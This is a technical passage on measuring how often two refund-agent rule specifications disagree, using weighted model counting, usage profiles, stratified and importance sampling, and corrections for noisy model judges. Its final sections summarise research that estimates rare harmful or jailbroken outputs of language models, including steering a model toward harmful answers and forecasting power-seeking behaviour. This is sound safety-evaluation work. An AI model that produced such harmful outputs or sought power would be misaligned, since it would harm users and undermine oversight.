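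Fichte and Hecher weight their example "(a or b) and (c or d)" by making a, b, c and d true with probabilities 0.75, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. The first clause then holds with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.825 and the second with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, so the weighted count is 0.825 × 0.92 = 0.759. If every weight is 1/2, the result is 9/16, the fraction of all assignments that satisfy the formula.

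For the refund agent, suppose the fields are independent and have these probabilities:

| Field | Probability |
|---|---|
| Customer is verified | 0.95 |
| Supervisor has approved | 0.10 |
| Order is at most 90 days old | 0.97 |
| Amount is at most $20 | 0.30 |
| Amount is $21 to $499 | 0.60 |
| Amount is exactly $500 | 0.02 |
| Amount is above $500 | 0.08 |

An A-only request has a verified customer and no approval, and is either for exactly $500 or for less than $500 on an old order. A B-only request has an unverified customer and an amount of at most $20, and either a supervisor has approved it or the order is recent. The two shares are therefore:

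A-only: 0.95 × 0.90 × (0.02 + 0.90 × 0.03) = 4.02%

B-only: 0.05 × 0.30 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 1.46%

The deployment share is 5.48%, or about one request in 18. The uniform shares were 7.89% for A-only, 0.69% for B-only and 8.59% in total. The seven classes of disagreement changed much more than the total:

| Customer | Supervisor | Amount | Order age | Uniform share | Deployment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
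| verified | not approved | 0–20 | over 90 | 0.33% | 0.77% |
| verified | not approved | 21–499 | over 90 | 7.54% | 1.54% |
| verified | not approved | 500 | up to 90 | 0.0087% | 1.66% |
| verified | not approved | 500 | over 90 | 0.016% | 0.05% |
| unverified | approved | 0–20 | up to 90 | 0.18% | 0.15% |
| unverified | approved | 0–20 | over 90 | 0.33% | 0.005% |
| unverified | not approved | 0–20 | up to 90 | 0.18% | 1.31% |

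The largest change is for verified customers who request exactly $500 on a recent order without approval. This class has 91 of the 90,043 disagreements, but it accounts for 30% of the deployment share because customers often request $500 and most orders are recent. The A-only side is also no longer dominant. It has eleven times as many inputs as the B-only side, but less than three times the probability.

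A counter that works on bits needs some help with the amounts. The ten bits of the amount are not independent, and no choice of weights for them gives these four probabilities. Three extra yes/no variables solve the problem:

- "at most $20", with weight 0.30;
- "below $500, if above $20", with weight 0.60/0.70 = 6/7;
- "exactly $500, if at least $500", with weight 0.02/0.10 = 1/5.

If the amount is at most $20, the other two variables don't affect the verdicts. Each variable can then take either of its two values, but the weights of those values add up to 1, so the total stays the same.

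### Fields that depend on each other

Real fields are rarely independent. Suppose 90% of unverified customers' requests are for at most $20. The figure for verified customers must then be 26.8% to keep the overall figure at 30%. If larger requests keep their proportions among the three higher ranges, every field still has the probabilities listed above. But the B-only share triples to 4.38%, which is more than the new A-only share of 4.08%.

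Without knowing how the fields depend on each other, we can conclude from these probabilities only that the deployment share is between 0% and 10%. The share would be 0% if unverified customers never asked for small refunds and a supervisor approved every request that was for exactly $500 or concerned an old order.

The formula can include such a dependence. The variable "at most $20" gets weight 1 for both values, and two new variables have the probabilities as their weights, 0.268 for verified customers and 0.90 for the rest. Extra clauses then make "at most $20" equal to whichever new variable applies to the customer.

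*Specialising Model Counting for Probabilistic Inference* (Dubray, 2025) describes the general technique of encoding a probabilistic model as a weighted formula. A Bayesian network, one common kind of model, records which fields depend on which others and gives each field a table of probabilities. A field that depends on five yes/no fields needs a probability for each of their 32 combinations, so each extra dependence requires more data.

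For rules about sequences, the probabilities can come from a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current state. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) shows how to turn a chain without cycles into a circuit for weighted counting. The chain for a session of fixed length has no cycles if each step gets its own copy of the states.

The weights can matter even more for sessions than for single requests. For example, a rule may require the agent to log each payment in the next step. If the agent pays in 10% of steps, independently, and logs 99.9% of its payments on time, its chance of breaking the rule in a 20-step session is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.001)^19, or 0.19%. The uniform share for the same rule and length was 99.6%.

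### Exact weighted counts

Exact counters need few changes to handle weights. When a counter branches on a variable, it multiplies each branch's result by the weight of the value assigned there, then adds the two. When a variable drops out of the formula, the counter multiplies the result by the sum of that variable's weights, which is 1 for probabilities, instead of by 2. In a decision diagram, the value of each node becomes a weighted average of the values of its two children. A compiled diagram or circuit can therefore be reused, with a single pass for each new distribution.

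Fichte and Hecher list 17 exact counters that accept weights. Only six of them handle numbers with arbitrary precision, and the others may lose a little precision. Five of the 17 also support projected counts, but only three can combine projection with weights.

Projection can give a misleading result when the fields have probabilities. Dubray defines the weighted projected count as the total weight of the combinations of values for the chosen variables that appear in at least one solution. For every amount up to $500, A and B disagree on at least one request, so projecting the refund agent's region onto the amount gives 0.92. This is the probability that a request has an amount for which disagreement is *possible*, and it is 17 times the deployment share. A projection used to compute the deployment share should remove only helper variables, not fields with their own probabilities.

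If an exact count takes too long, Dubray's solver, Schlandals, can return a lower and an upper bound that are certain, unlike the bounds of a hashing method, which hold only with high probability. The idea is to add up the weight of inputs known to be outside the region as well as the weight of those known to be inside. For the refund agent, three groups of requests are outside it:

- requests above $500, with weight 0.08;
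- other requests from verified customers with approval, with weight 0.0874;
- requests below $500 from verified customers without approval, on recent orders, with weight 0.7464.

Together these rule out 91.4% of the probability, so the deployment share is at most 8.6%. If the search has also found the unapproved requests for exactly $500 from verified customers, the share is at least 1.7%. If the limit is 10%, the search could stop there.

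Listing the most likely disagreements individually may also be useful. *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights* (2026) treats this as a separate task, in which the solver returns each solution with its weight. A weighted count is the special case that returns only the sum of the weights.

### Hashing with weights, and the problem of tilt

Hashing methods can also estimate weighted counts. *Distribution-Aware Sampling and Weighted Model Counting for SAT* (Chakraborty, Meel and colleagues, 2014) presents WeightMC, which adapts ApproxMC by looking for cells with roughly equal weight instead of roughly equal numbers of solutions. It provides the same kind of (ε, δ) guarantee, but the computation it needs can grow with the tilt, the ratio of the largest solution weight to the smallest.

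The variance of a cell's weight shows why. With m parity constraints, each disagreement lands in the cell with probability 1/2^m. If the mean weight of a cell is μ and the heaviest disagreement has weight w_max, pairwise independence gives

variance ≤ (sum of all squared weights) / 2^m ≤ w_max × μ

The standard deviation is therefore at most √(w_max/μ) times the mean. For a reliable estimate, a cell must weigh many times as much as the heaviest disagreement. A cell that weighs 73 times as much could contain up to 73ρ disagreements, where ρ is the tilt, and the solver would have to list them all.

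For the refund agent, suppose all values within each range of amounts and ages are equally likely. The heaviest disagreement is a request for exactly $500 on a recent order, and the lightest is an approved request from an unverified customer with an old order. The tilt, which is the ratio of their weights, is about 14,000, so a cell might have to hold a million disagreements, far more than the whole region contains. Counting A-only and B-only disagreements separately reduces the tilt to about 940 and 530 respectively, but the solver might still have to list most of the region.

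Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the tilt is often small when human experts roughly estimate the probabilities. This argument is less convincing for probabilities from usage logs, where a few routine requests can be thousands of times as common as the rest. For large tilts, they offer a variant that needs a pseudo-Boolean solver, which handles weighted sums of true/false variables. Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020) note in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* that this approach scales poorly.

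### Replacing weights with extra variables

Another option is to turn the weighted count into an ordinary one by giving likely inputs more copies. Chakraborty, Fried and colleagues, in *From Weighted to Unweighted Model Counting*, do this for weights of the form k/2^m. They add m new variables and a formula that has exactly k solutions over them. For 5/16, the formula is

a₁ and (a₂ or (a₃ and a₄))

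The formula has five solutions out of 16 assignments: four with a₁ and a₂ true, and one with a₂ false and the other three true. Each digit except the last in 0101, the binary form of 5, determines a connector, with 0 giving "and" and 1 giving "or". Tying the weighted variable to this formula gives five copies of the variable's true value and eleven of its false value.

Few real probabilities are exact multiples of 1/16. Rounding the probability of a verified customer from 0.95 to 15/16 changes it by only 1.3%, but it raises the probability of an unverified customer from 0.05 to 0.0625, which would make the B-only share 25% too high. Such errors multiply across many fields, and Dudek and colleagues found that rounding could make an estimate wrong by a factor of more than 10^8, even with simple weights.

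Their tool, DeWeight, avoids rounding by using one formula for the true value and another for the false value. For 0.95, or 19/20, the first formula has 19 solutions and the second has one. All the refund agent's probabilities can be encoded this way:

| Variable | Probability | Copies if true | Copies if false | New variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 19/20 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| Approved | 1/10 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
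| At most 90 days old | 97/100 | 97 | 3 | 7 |
| At most $20 | 3/10 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Below $500, if above $20 | 6/7 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Exactly $500, if at least $500 | 1/5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

An ordinary counter finds 383,460 copies of inputs on which the two specifications disagree. Dividing by 7,000,000, the product of the denominators, gives exactly 5.478%. The new variables are meant to change the count, unlike the helper variables from bit-blasting, which must leave it the same.

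DeWeight passes the new formula to ApproxMC, so the estimate has the usual guarantee. Tilt is no longer a problem because every solution of the new formula counts equally. The refund agent's formula gains 24 variables, and very small probabilities require more. A value with a one-in-a-million chance adds 20 by itself.

### Continuous inputs

Counting does not work for a field that can take any value in a range, such as a risk score between 0 and 1. Weighted model integration instead integrates a probability density over the values that fit each combination of the yes/no conditions, then adds the results.

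Suppose specification A permits unapproved refunds for risk scores up to 0.8, B permits them only up to 0.7, and both permit every approved refund. Low scores are more common, with density 2(1 − s) at score s, so the probability of a score between 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05. If 90% of requests are unapproved, regardless of score, A and B disagree on 4.5% of requests in deployment. If scores were evenly spread, they would disagree on 9%.

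*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) applies this method to neural networks and models made of decision trees. One task is checking whether two such models are equivalent, which is close to comparing two specifications. The conditions on the continuous variables must be linear. Most exact solvers work with piecewise polynomial densities, while sampling methods can use others, such as the normal distribution. Morettin and colleagues say that large systems still pose several scaling problems.

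Dividing the score into small steps would allow an ordinary count, but Borges, Filieri and colleagues, in *Iterative Distribution-Aware Sampling for Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, criticise this approach as imprecise and computationally demanding.

### Usage profiles

Software engineers have a simpler way to describe a deployment distribution, called a usage profile, which divides all inputs into scenarios and gives each scenario a probability. Inputs within a scenario are treated as equally likely. *Reliability Analysis in Symbolic Pathfinder*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and Visser, combines a usage profile with symbolic execution to calculate the probability that a program finishes without failure. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of concrete values and finds which inputs lead down each path.

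The same formula works for a disagreement region D. If scenario c_j has probability p_j, then

deployment share = sum over j of p_j × #(D and c_j) / #(c_j)

Each # is an ordinary count, so any counter can compute it without support for weights.

The deployment share depends on the choice of scenarios. Suppose the refund agent's profile has only two ranges of amounts, "at most $500" with probability 0.92 and "above $500" with 0.08. The profile then spreads the 0.92 evenly over 501 amounts, so exactly $500 gets 0.18% instead of 2%. The deployment share becomes 2.70%, about half the value from the finer ranges. Scenarios should therefore separate values that the rules treat differently, and should also separate common values, such as round amounts, from the rest.

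Filieri and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the profile. Their example is a simplified controller that moves an aircraft flap while the wind pushes on it. It fails if the flap leaves its permitted range. They compared a weak and a strong actuator for a single movement:

| Actuator | Success in weak wind | Success in strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60.2% | 51.9% |
| Strong | 79.2% | 52.2% |

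The strong actuator is 19 percentage points better in weak wind but only 0.3 points better in strong wind. An engineer with only the strong-wind profile might see no reason to pay for it.

Programs with loops may have paths that the analysis doesn't finish. When the strong actuator could move repeatedly in weak wind, the deepest search found success for 65.9% of the probability and left 1.1% undecided, so the true figure was between 65.9% and 67.0%. Reporting the undecided part separately would work equally well when comparing specifications written as code.

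Filieri, Pasareanu and Yang (2015), in *Quantification of Software Changes through Probabilistic Symbolic Execution*, extended this approach from one program to successive versions. They calculated the percentage of inputs that a change affects and how the change alters the probability of events such as a failed check or successful termination. These figures can be used to rank changes, and the method saves work by exploiting similarities between versions. For a constraint specification, the first figure corresponds to the size of the disagreement region and the second to the change in how often the specification permits a request. Both are useful because the second can be zero even if many verdicts change.

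*Improving Automatic Software Repair with Probabilistic Symbolic Execution* (Rudolph, 2015) uses a related measure to choose between automatic bug fixes. Several fixes may pass all the available tests but behave differently on other inputs, so the tool picks the one that changes the program's execution paths least. Minimizing path changes differs slightly from minimizing changed verdicts, because a rewritten rule can follow different paths and still permit the same requests.

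### Where the probabilities come from

Usage logs are the obvious source of probabilities, but they describe behaviour under the old rule. Suppose the shop has been using A and logs only the refunds it pays. Under A, the shop never pays unverified customers, so the log contains none of them and the estimated B-only share is zero. The estimated total disagreement would be the A-only share of paid refunds, 4.56%.

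A log of all requests, including refused ones, is better but still incomplete, because customers who know they need a verified identity may not ask, and an agent given the rule may not propose the payment. These missing requests are the ones B would newly permit.

Behaviour can also change once the new rule takes effect. Suppose small requests from unverified customers triple because word spreads that the shop now pays them. The B-only share then rises from 1.46% to 4.25%, and the total rises to 8.15%. Customers can also adapt in ways that reduce disagreement. Some may ask for exactly $500 under A because it allows that amount without a supervisor. If they all switch to $499 under B, the total falls to 3.82%. You can't tell from a log recorded before the change which will happen.

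A log can also miss rare requests entirely. Approved small refunds to unverified customers on old orders make up about one request in 22,000, so a log of 10,000 requests has a 64% chance of containing none. If it contains none and the distribution copies the log's frequencies, the weighted count for this class is zero. Estimating each field's frequencies separately avoids the zero because the log has many old orders and some unverified customers, but it assumes that the fields are independent.

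Even without bias, a short log gives imprecise probabilities. With 400 requests, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points for the 5% estimate for unverified customers and 0.7 points for the 2% estimate for requests of exactly $500. The second error matters more because it changes the deployment share by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.3 for the first. More data about requests for exactly $500 would therefore improve the result most.

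*Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) automates this kind of analysis. Its method computes the variance of the weighted count from the variance of each weight, which also shows which probabilities contribute most to the uncertainty. The method is efficient for one family of compiled circuits, but the paper proves that some other forms that allow fast weighted counts do not allow fast variance calculations unless P = NP. The variance reflects only the uncertainty that someone has put into the weights, so a large log of paid refunds would give a small variance even though it omits every unverified customer.

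An evaluator with enough logged requests can skip the weights and run both specifications on a sample of them. *MCPA* (2019) presents such direct measurement as an alternative to writing a usage profile by hand. Direct measurement avoids errors in the profile, but the sample still reflects the old rule's effects on the log.

### Choosing between the two shares

The uniform share can be calculated without a forecast of how often each input will occur. Two teams with the same specifications and input space will get the same figure, and it won't change with the season or the customer base. It also includes inputs that nobody has sent yet, so it is suitable for comparing successive edits to a rule and for a system that has no users yet.

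The main weakness of the unweighted share is that it depends on the input space. The deployment share, however, would stay at 5.48% if the refund agent's highest amount rose to $65,535, because requests for the new amounts would still be part of the 8% above $500. Switching to cents would not change it either, as long as the same requests arrive.

Morettin and colleagues treat the input distribution as part of the requirement and use a uniform one if no better is available. That default is reasonable for a calculation but a poor forecast for the refund agent, because it assumes that half of all customers are unverified and that most requests exceed $500. Without usage data, the uniform share is best read as a comparison of the rules, not an estimate of how often they will disagree.

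The deployment share is the fraction of requests that will get different verdicts from the two specifications, but only if the forecast holds. It is the better figure for estimating complaints, losses or extra work for supervisors. It is unsuitable for assessing the risk from deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose the rare inputs on which the specifications differ.

### Reporting a range

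A single deployment share hides how much depends on the forecast. A more informative procedure is:

1. Estimate a base distribution from logs, and note which requests the old rule would have kept out.
2. Write down several plausible alternatives, including changes in behaviour after the new rule takes effect.
3. Compute both one-sided shares under each distribution.
4. Report the lowest and highest values, with the uniform shares beside them.

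The refund agent's results might look like this:

| Distribution | A-only | B-only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | 4.02% | 1.46% | 5.48% |
| Unverified customers mostly want small refunds | 4.08% | 4.38% | 8.46% |
| Small requests from unverified customers triple | 3.90% | 4.25% | 8.15% |
| Requests for $500 become requests for $499 | 2.36% | 1.46% | 3.82% |
| Old orders rise from 3% to 12% after a holiday | 10.94% | 1.34% | 12.28% |
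| Uniform, for comparison | 7.89% | 0.69% | 8.59% |

The deployment share ranges from 3.8% to 12.3% across the five distributions in the table, though other distributions could give shares outside that range. In all five, the B-only share is at least about twice its uniform value, so the uniform share understates how often B would pay unverified customers.

A range also helps if the shop has a limit. If that limit is 10% of requests, four of the distributions stay below it, but the holiday one does not. Let t be the share of requests that concern orders more than 90 days old. If the other probabilities stay at their base values, the deployment share is 3.21% + 0.756t, which reaches 10% when t is 9.0%. The shop can then check its records from past holidays for whether requests about such old orders have ever been that common.

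## Estimating the share by sampling

A tester can also estimate either share by drawing inputs at random, getting both verdicts on each and counting how often they differ. This doesn't require a formula, so it works when people or language models apply the rules. It also works when the deployment distribution exists only as a request log, or as a simulator that produces requests without giving their probabilities. The precision depends on the number of draws and the size of the share, not on the number of possible inputs, so a thousand draws estimate a given share as precisely in a space of 2^1000 inputs as in the refund agent's space of 2^20.

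### The estimate and its interval

If the specifications disagree on k of n independent draws, the estimated share is k/n. Uniform draws estimate the uniform share, and draws from the deployment distribution estimate the deployment share. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share.

Suppose the shop draws 1,000 requests from a log of all requests, and A and B disagree on 55 of them, which gives an estimate of 5.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval puts a range around this figure without relying on a bell-curve approximation. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two equations that define it. At 95% confidence, the lower end L and the upper end U satisfy

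sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × L^i × (1 − L)^(n−i) = 0.025

sum from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n−i) = 0.025

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. In other words, a share of L would produce 55 or more disagreements only 2.5% of the time, and a share of U would produce 55 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval here is 4.2% to 7.1%. If 40 of the disagreements are A-only and 15 are B-only, the separate intervals are 2.9% to 5.4% and 0.8% to 2.5%. They cover only the luck of the draw, not the bias of a log that the old rule has shaped.

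If no draw shows a disagreement, L is zero and U is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. A tester who needs only an upper bound can put the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 draws without a disagreement, the share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) warns that two other common methods, the ordinary bootstrap and Student's t interval, can return a range from zero to zero in this case, even though the sample doesn't prove that the specifications never differ.

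Certifiers of language models use the same interval. *Lumos* (2025) describes requirements such as "at least 99% of responses are safe" over a defined distribution of prompts. The certifier draws prompts independently, counts the acceptable responses and computes the interval. By the equations above, certifying a 99% requirement at 95% confidence takes at least 368 prompts, even if every response is acceptable. The certificate applies only to the distribution the prompts came from.

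Logged requests are often not independent. An agent may retry a refused refund nine times, and all ten requests then get the same pair of verdicts. If the whole log looks like this, 1,000 requests contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval above is far too narrow. Drawing one request per session avoids the problem, but if sessions differ in length, it estimates the share of sessions rather than of requests.

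### How many draws a small region needs

The draws needed grow as the share shrinks. The table gives the number for a 95% chance of at least one hit, and the number for an estimate within 10% of the true share at 95% confidence, which is about 384 × (1 − p)/p:

| Target | Share | Draws for one hit | Draws for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region, uniform | 8.59% | 34 | 4,100 |
| Whole region, deployment | 5.48% | 54 | 6,600 |
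| B-only side, uniform | 0.69% | 430 | 54,900 |
| 91 inputs at exactly $500, uniform | 0.0087% | 34,500 | 4.4 million |

The last row is the class of unapproved $500 refunds to verified customers on recent orders, which contains 91 inputs. Estimating its share to within 10% by uniform sampling takes four times as many draws as there are inputs in the whole space, so trying every input would be faster. But these 91 inputs account for 1.66% of requests in deployment, so 180 draws from the deployment log have a 95% chance of including at least one.

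The aircraft-flap controller from the discussion of usage profiles shows the same effect. In the version Borges and colleagues analysed, the flap leaves its permitted range with probability 0.04% in weak wind and 8.43% in strong wind, so 10% precision takes about 960,000 draws in weak wind and 4,200 in strong wind.

### Stratifying by rule clause

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The clauses of the rules suggest where to divide:

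1. List the conditions that can change a verdict, such as "amount at most 20" or "order at most 90 days old".
2. Divide the inputs by their answers to some of these conditions.
3. Find each stratum's probability w_j, from the log or by counting.
4. Draw n_j inputs from stratum j and find the proportion d_j on which the specifications disagree.
5. Add up w_j × d_j over all strata.

The variance of the result is the sum of w_j² × d_j(1 − d_j)/n_j. A stratum in which every input gets the same comparison result adds nothing to it, so good strata separate agreement from disagreement. For the refund agent's deployment share, 1,000 draws in total give these standard errors, in percentage points:

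| Strata | Draws in proportion to w_j | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | – |
| Four amount ranges | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Amount ranges and order age | 0.44 | 0.25 |

With both conditions and the best allocation, 1,000 draws give an estimate as precise as about 8,100 ordinary draws would. If a supervisor has to judge every case by hand, that means about 7,100 fewer cases to judge.

The best allocation makes n_j proportional to w_j × √(d_j(1 − d_j)). The tester doesn't know this quantity in advance but can estimate it from a small pilot sample. A stratum without disagreements in the pilot would then get no further draws, and any rare disagreement in it would stay hidden, so every stratum should keep a minimum number of draws. Borges and colleagues automate the reallocation, repeatedly moving effort to the parts of the problem that contribute most to the error.

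If the rules exist as code, strata that the sample has already covered can be counted exactly and removed from further sampling. *Statistical Symbolic Execution with Informed Sampling*, by Filieri, Păsăreanu and colleagues, uses a program with three inputs from 1 to 1,000 that fails only when all three equal 500. Only one input combination in a billion fails, and ordinary sampling had not found it after 20,000 draws.

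The method samples paths through the program instead of single inputs. After following the most common path, it counts the 949 million inputs on that path, analyses them exactly and removes them. The chance that the next sample takes the branch where the first input is 500 then rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 51. Removing another path with 50 million inputs leaves only that branch, which contains the failure.

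### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which disagreements are more common. It then corrects for the change with weights. If p(x) is the probability of input x under the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability under the proposal, the estimate is

(1/n) × sum over the draws in D of p(x) / q(x)

The average of this estimate is exactly right as long as the proposal can produce every disagreement that p can produce.

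To estimate the share of the 91 inputs at $500 under uniform weighting, a tester could set the amount to $500 in half of the draws and choose it uniformly in the other half. About 4.4% of draws then land among the 91 inputs, each with a weight of 2/1,025. An estimate within 10% takes about 8,300 draws instead of 4.4 million. This sampling method suits only this target. It roughly doubles the variance when estimating the uniform share of the whole region, because half of the draws go to a single amount.

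A bad proposal can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose old orders are 3% of real requests, but the tester knows that A and B often differ on them and so makes them 99% of the draws. Each old order has a weight of about 0.03 and each recent one a weight of 97. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten recent orders, and in 73% of samples A and B agree on all of them. The estimate is then about 2.4%, with an apparent margin of error of less than 0.1 points, while the true share is 5.48%. In the remaining samples, each disagreement on a recent order adds 9.7 points to the estimate.

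Several signs reveal the problem:

- A handful of draws hold most of the total weight. Here ten draws hold 97% of it.
- The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) over all draws, is tiny. Here it is about 11 out of 1,000.
- The estimate stays flat for a long time and then jumps upward.
- Two runs with different proposals give results outside each other's intervals.

These signs can be absent if the proposal never reaches part of the region. A simple way to protect against this is to take a fixed fraction of the draws from the original distribution. If that fraction is one half, no weight can exceed 2. In the example, the standard error is then 0.77 points, slightly worse than the 0.72 from ordinary sampling, but the estimate no longer misses recent orders.

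### Multilevel splitting

For very small regions, it may be hard to guess a useful proposal. Multilevel splitting approaches the region in stages, using a score that rises as an input gets closer to it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, write the probability of reaching the final score as a product:

P(score ≥ L_K) = product over k of P(score ≥ L_k, given score ≥ L_(k−1))

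The procedure is:

1. Draw a population of inputs and score each one.
2. Set a threshold that a moderate fraction of them reach, and record the fraction.
3. Discard the inputs below the threshold and copy the survivors to refill the population.
4. Change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes an input below the threshold.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches the region, then multiply the recorded fractions.

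For the 91 inputs at $500, the score could be the closeness of the amount to $500. With uniform draws, the successive fractions might be:

| Stage | Fraction |
|---|---|
| Amount within $100 of $500 | 201/1,024 |
| Within $20 | 41/201 |
| Within $4 | 9/41 |
| Exactly $500 | 1/9 |
| Verified, unapproved and recent | 91/1,024 |

Their product is 91/2^20, the correct share. If the draws at each stage were independent, about 57,000 in total would be enough for 10% precision, but the copies are related to one another, so more are needed. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at a stage can make the final probability very inaccurate.

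The score is the harder requirement to meet. An amount can move gradually towards $500, but "verified" is either true or false, so it doesn't show when the region is near. A score can also guide the whole population towards one part of the region and leave a separate part unexplored. For rules that people apply, the score could be the share of reviewers who see a conflict.

Researchers have begun using the method on language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it without access to a model's internals, and *SCARCE* (2026) estimates how often jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety training, succeed across a fleet of models. Parulekar and Liu tested small models on outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over input text often found no examples and so gave an estimate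 of zero. Their splitting method often had the smallest error when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, a weighting that may suit a safety audit.

### From the count to the deployment share

An exact or approximate count of the region can also lead to its deployment share:

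deployment share = |D| × (mean of p(x) over inputs drawn uniformly from D)

This is true because the sum of any set of numbers is their count times their mean. The method requires a way to draw uniformly from the region, which some counting tools provide. It also requires the probability of each drawn input, so a simulator that only generates inputs is not enough.

The identity works well when the inputs in the region have similar probabilities. For example, if all values within each range of amounts and ages are equally likely, each of the 3,465 approved small refunds to unverified customers on old orders has a probability of 1.3 × 10^−8. A single draw then gives the exact share, 0.0045%. Sampling the log directly would take about 8.5 million requests to reach 10% precision.

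The result for the refund agent's whole region is much worse. Ninety-one inputs at $500 hold 30% of the region's probability, but 36% of samples of 1,000 disagreements include none of them, and those samples give an estimate of about 3.8% instead of 5.48%. For 10% precision, the identity needs about 36,000 draws from the region, compared with 6,600 from the log.

With an exact count and a deployment share of s, the identity needs fewer draws than direct sampling if

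variance of p(x) over D / (mean of p(x) over D)² < (1 − s)/s

For the refund agent, the left side is 93 and the right side is 17. Counting the $500 inputs separately and using the identity for the rest would remove most of the variance. If the count is approximate and only accurate to within a factor of 1.8, the share can be off by the same factor even if the mean is exact.

### Rare actions by a language model

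When a language model chooses an agent's actions, the same situation can lead to different actions on different runs. The deployment share depends on how often each situation arises and how often the model responds to it with a proposed action on which the specifications differ. Testing each situation only once can miss most of those actions.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for harmful answers, using 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks on five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The 74% figure counts requests that carry some risk and doesn't measure how often a user would see harm.

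The researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request by importance sampling, using a deliberately unsafe version of the model as the proposal. They made this version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. They weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A tester could use the same method to estimate the probability of an action on which A and B disagree, but would need the model's weights and a way to steer it towards such actions.

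The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10^−12 to 0.15% with the riskiest paraphrase. An estimate for one phrasing of a situation is therefore weak evidence about deployment, where users phrase things in many ways.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test set to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a much larger set of future queries is to produce a given behaviour. They estimate each test query's probability p of producing the behaviour, convert it to the score −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has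 a probability of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. If a straight line through these two points is extended, −log p falls by a quarter for each further factor of ten, so the forecast is 0.56% for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

The tests covered requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and misaligned choices such as seeking power. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate are good enough for a warning but too rough to report as a share. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which won't be true if users adapt.

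As with weighted counts, a search can give a certain lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues search a model's possible answers to one prompt, favouring those likely to be harmful, and add up the exact probabilities of the harmful ones they find. The bound is still valid if the search is poor, though weaker. Unlike Dubray's solver, their method gives no upper bound.

### The noise floor of a model judge

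If the specifications are texts, someone has to decide what each one permits in every sampled case. Language models can do this cheaply, but their mistakes create disagreements of their own. Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong with probability e, independently. If two specifications are identical, their verdicts differ when exactly one is wrong, which has probability

r = 2e(1 − e)

With e = 2%, two identical specifications appear to differ on 3.9% of inputs. This is the noise floor of the comparison. If the true share is d, the observed rate q is d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r, because a real disagreement shows up when both verdicts are right or both are wrong. Solving for d gives the correction

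d = (q − r) / (1 − 2r)

For the refund agent's deployment share of 5.48%, judges with different error rates would give these results:

| Error rate e | Noise floor r | Observed rate q |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 13.9% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 21.5% |

Smaller shares are much harder to estimate. If the true share is 0.5% and the judge's error rate is 2%, the observed disagreement rate is 4.4%. Two identical specifications would also produce 4.4% if the judge's error rate were 2.25%. Sampling more inputs cannot distinguish these cases, because the uncertainty is about the judge's error rate.

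### Limits of the correction

The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on every input. But *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated comparisons of pairs of answers and found that the judges were almost perfectly consistent on many questions and close to random on others. Suppose a 2% error rate comes entirely from 4% of inputs on which the judge guesses. Two identical specifications would then appear to differ on 2% of inputs, rather than the 3.9% expected under the formula's assumption, and the correction would give an impossible share of −2.1%.

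Errors may not be independent either. A judge that misreads a case may misread it the same way under both specifications, in which case the two errors cancel out. Using judges from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

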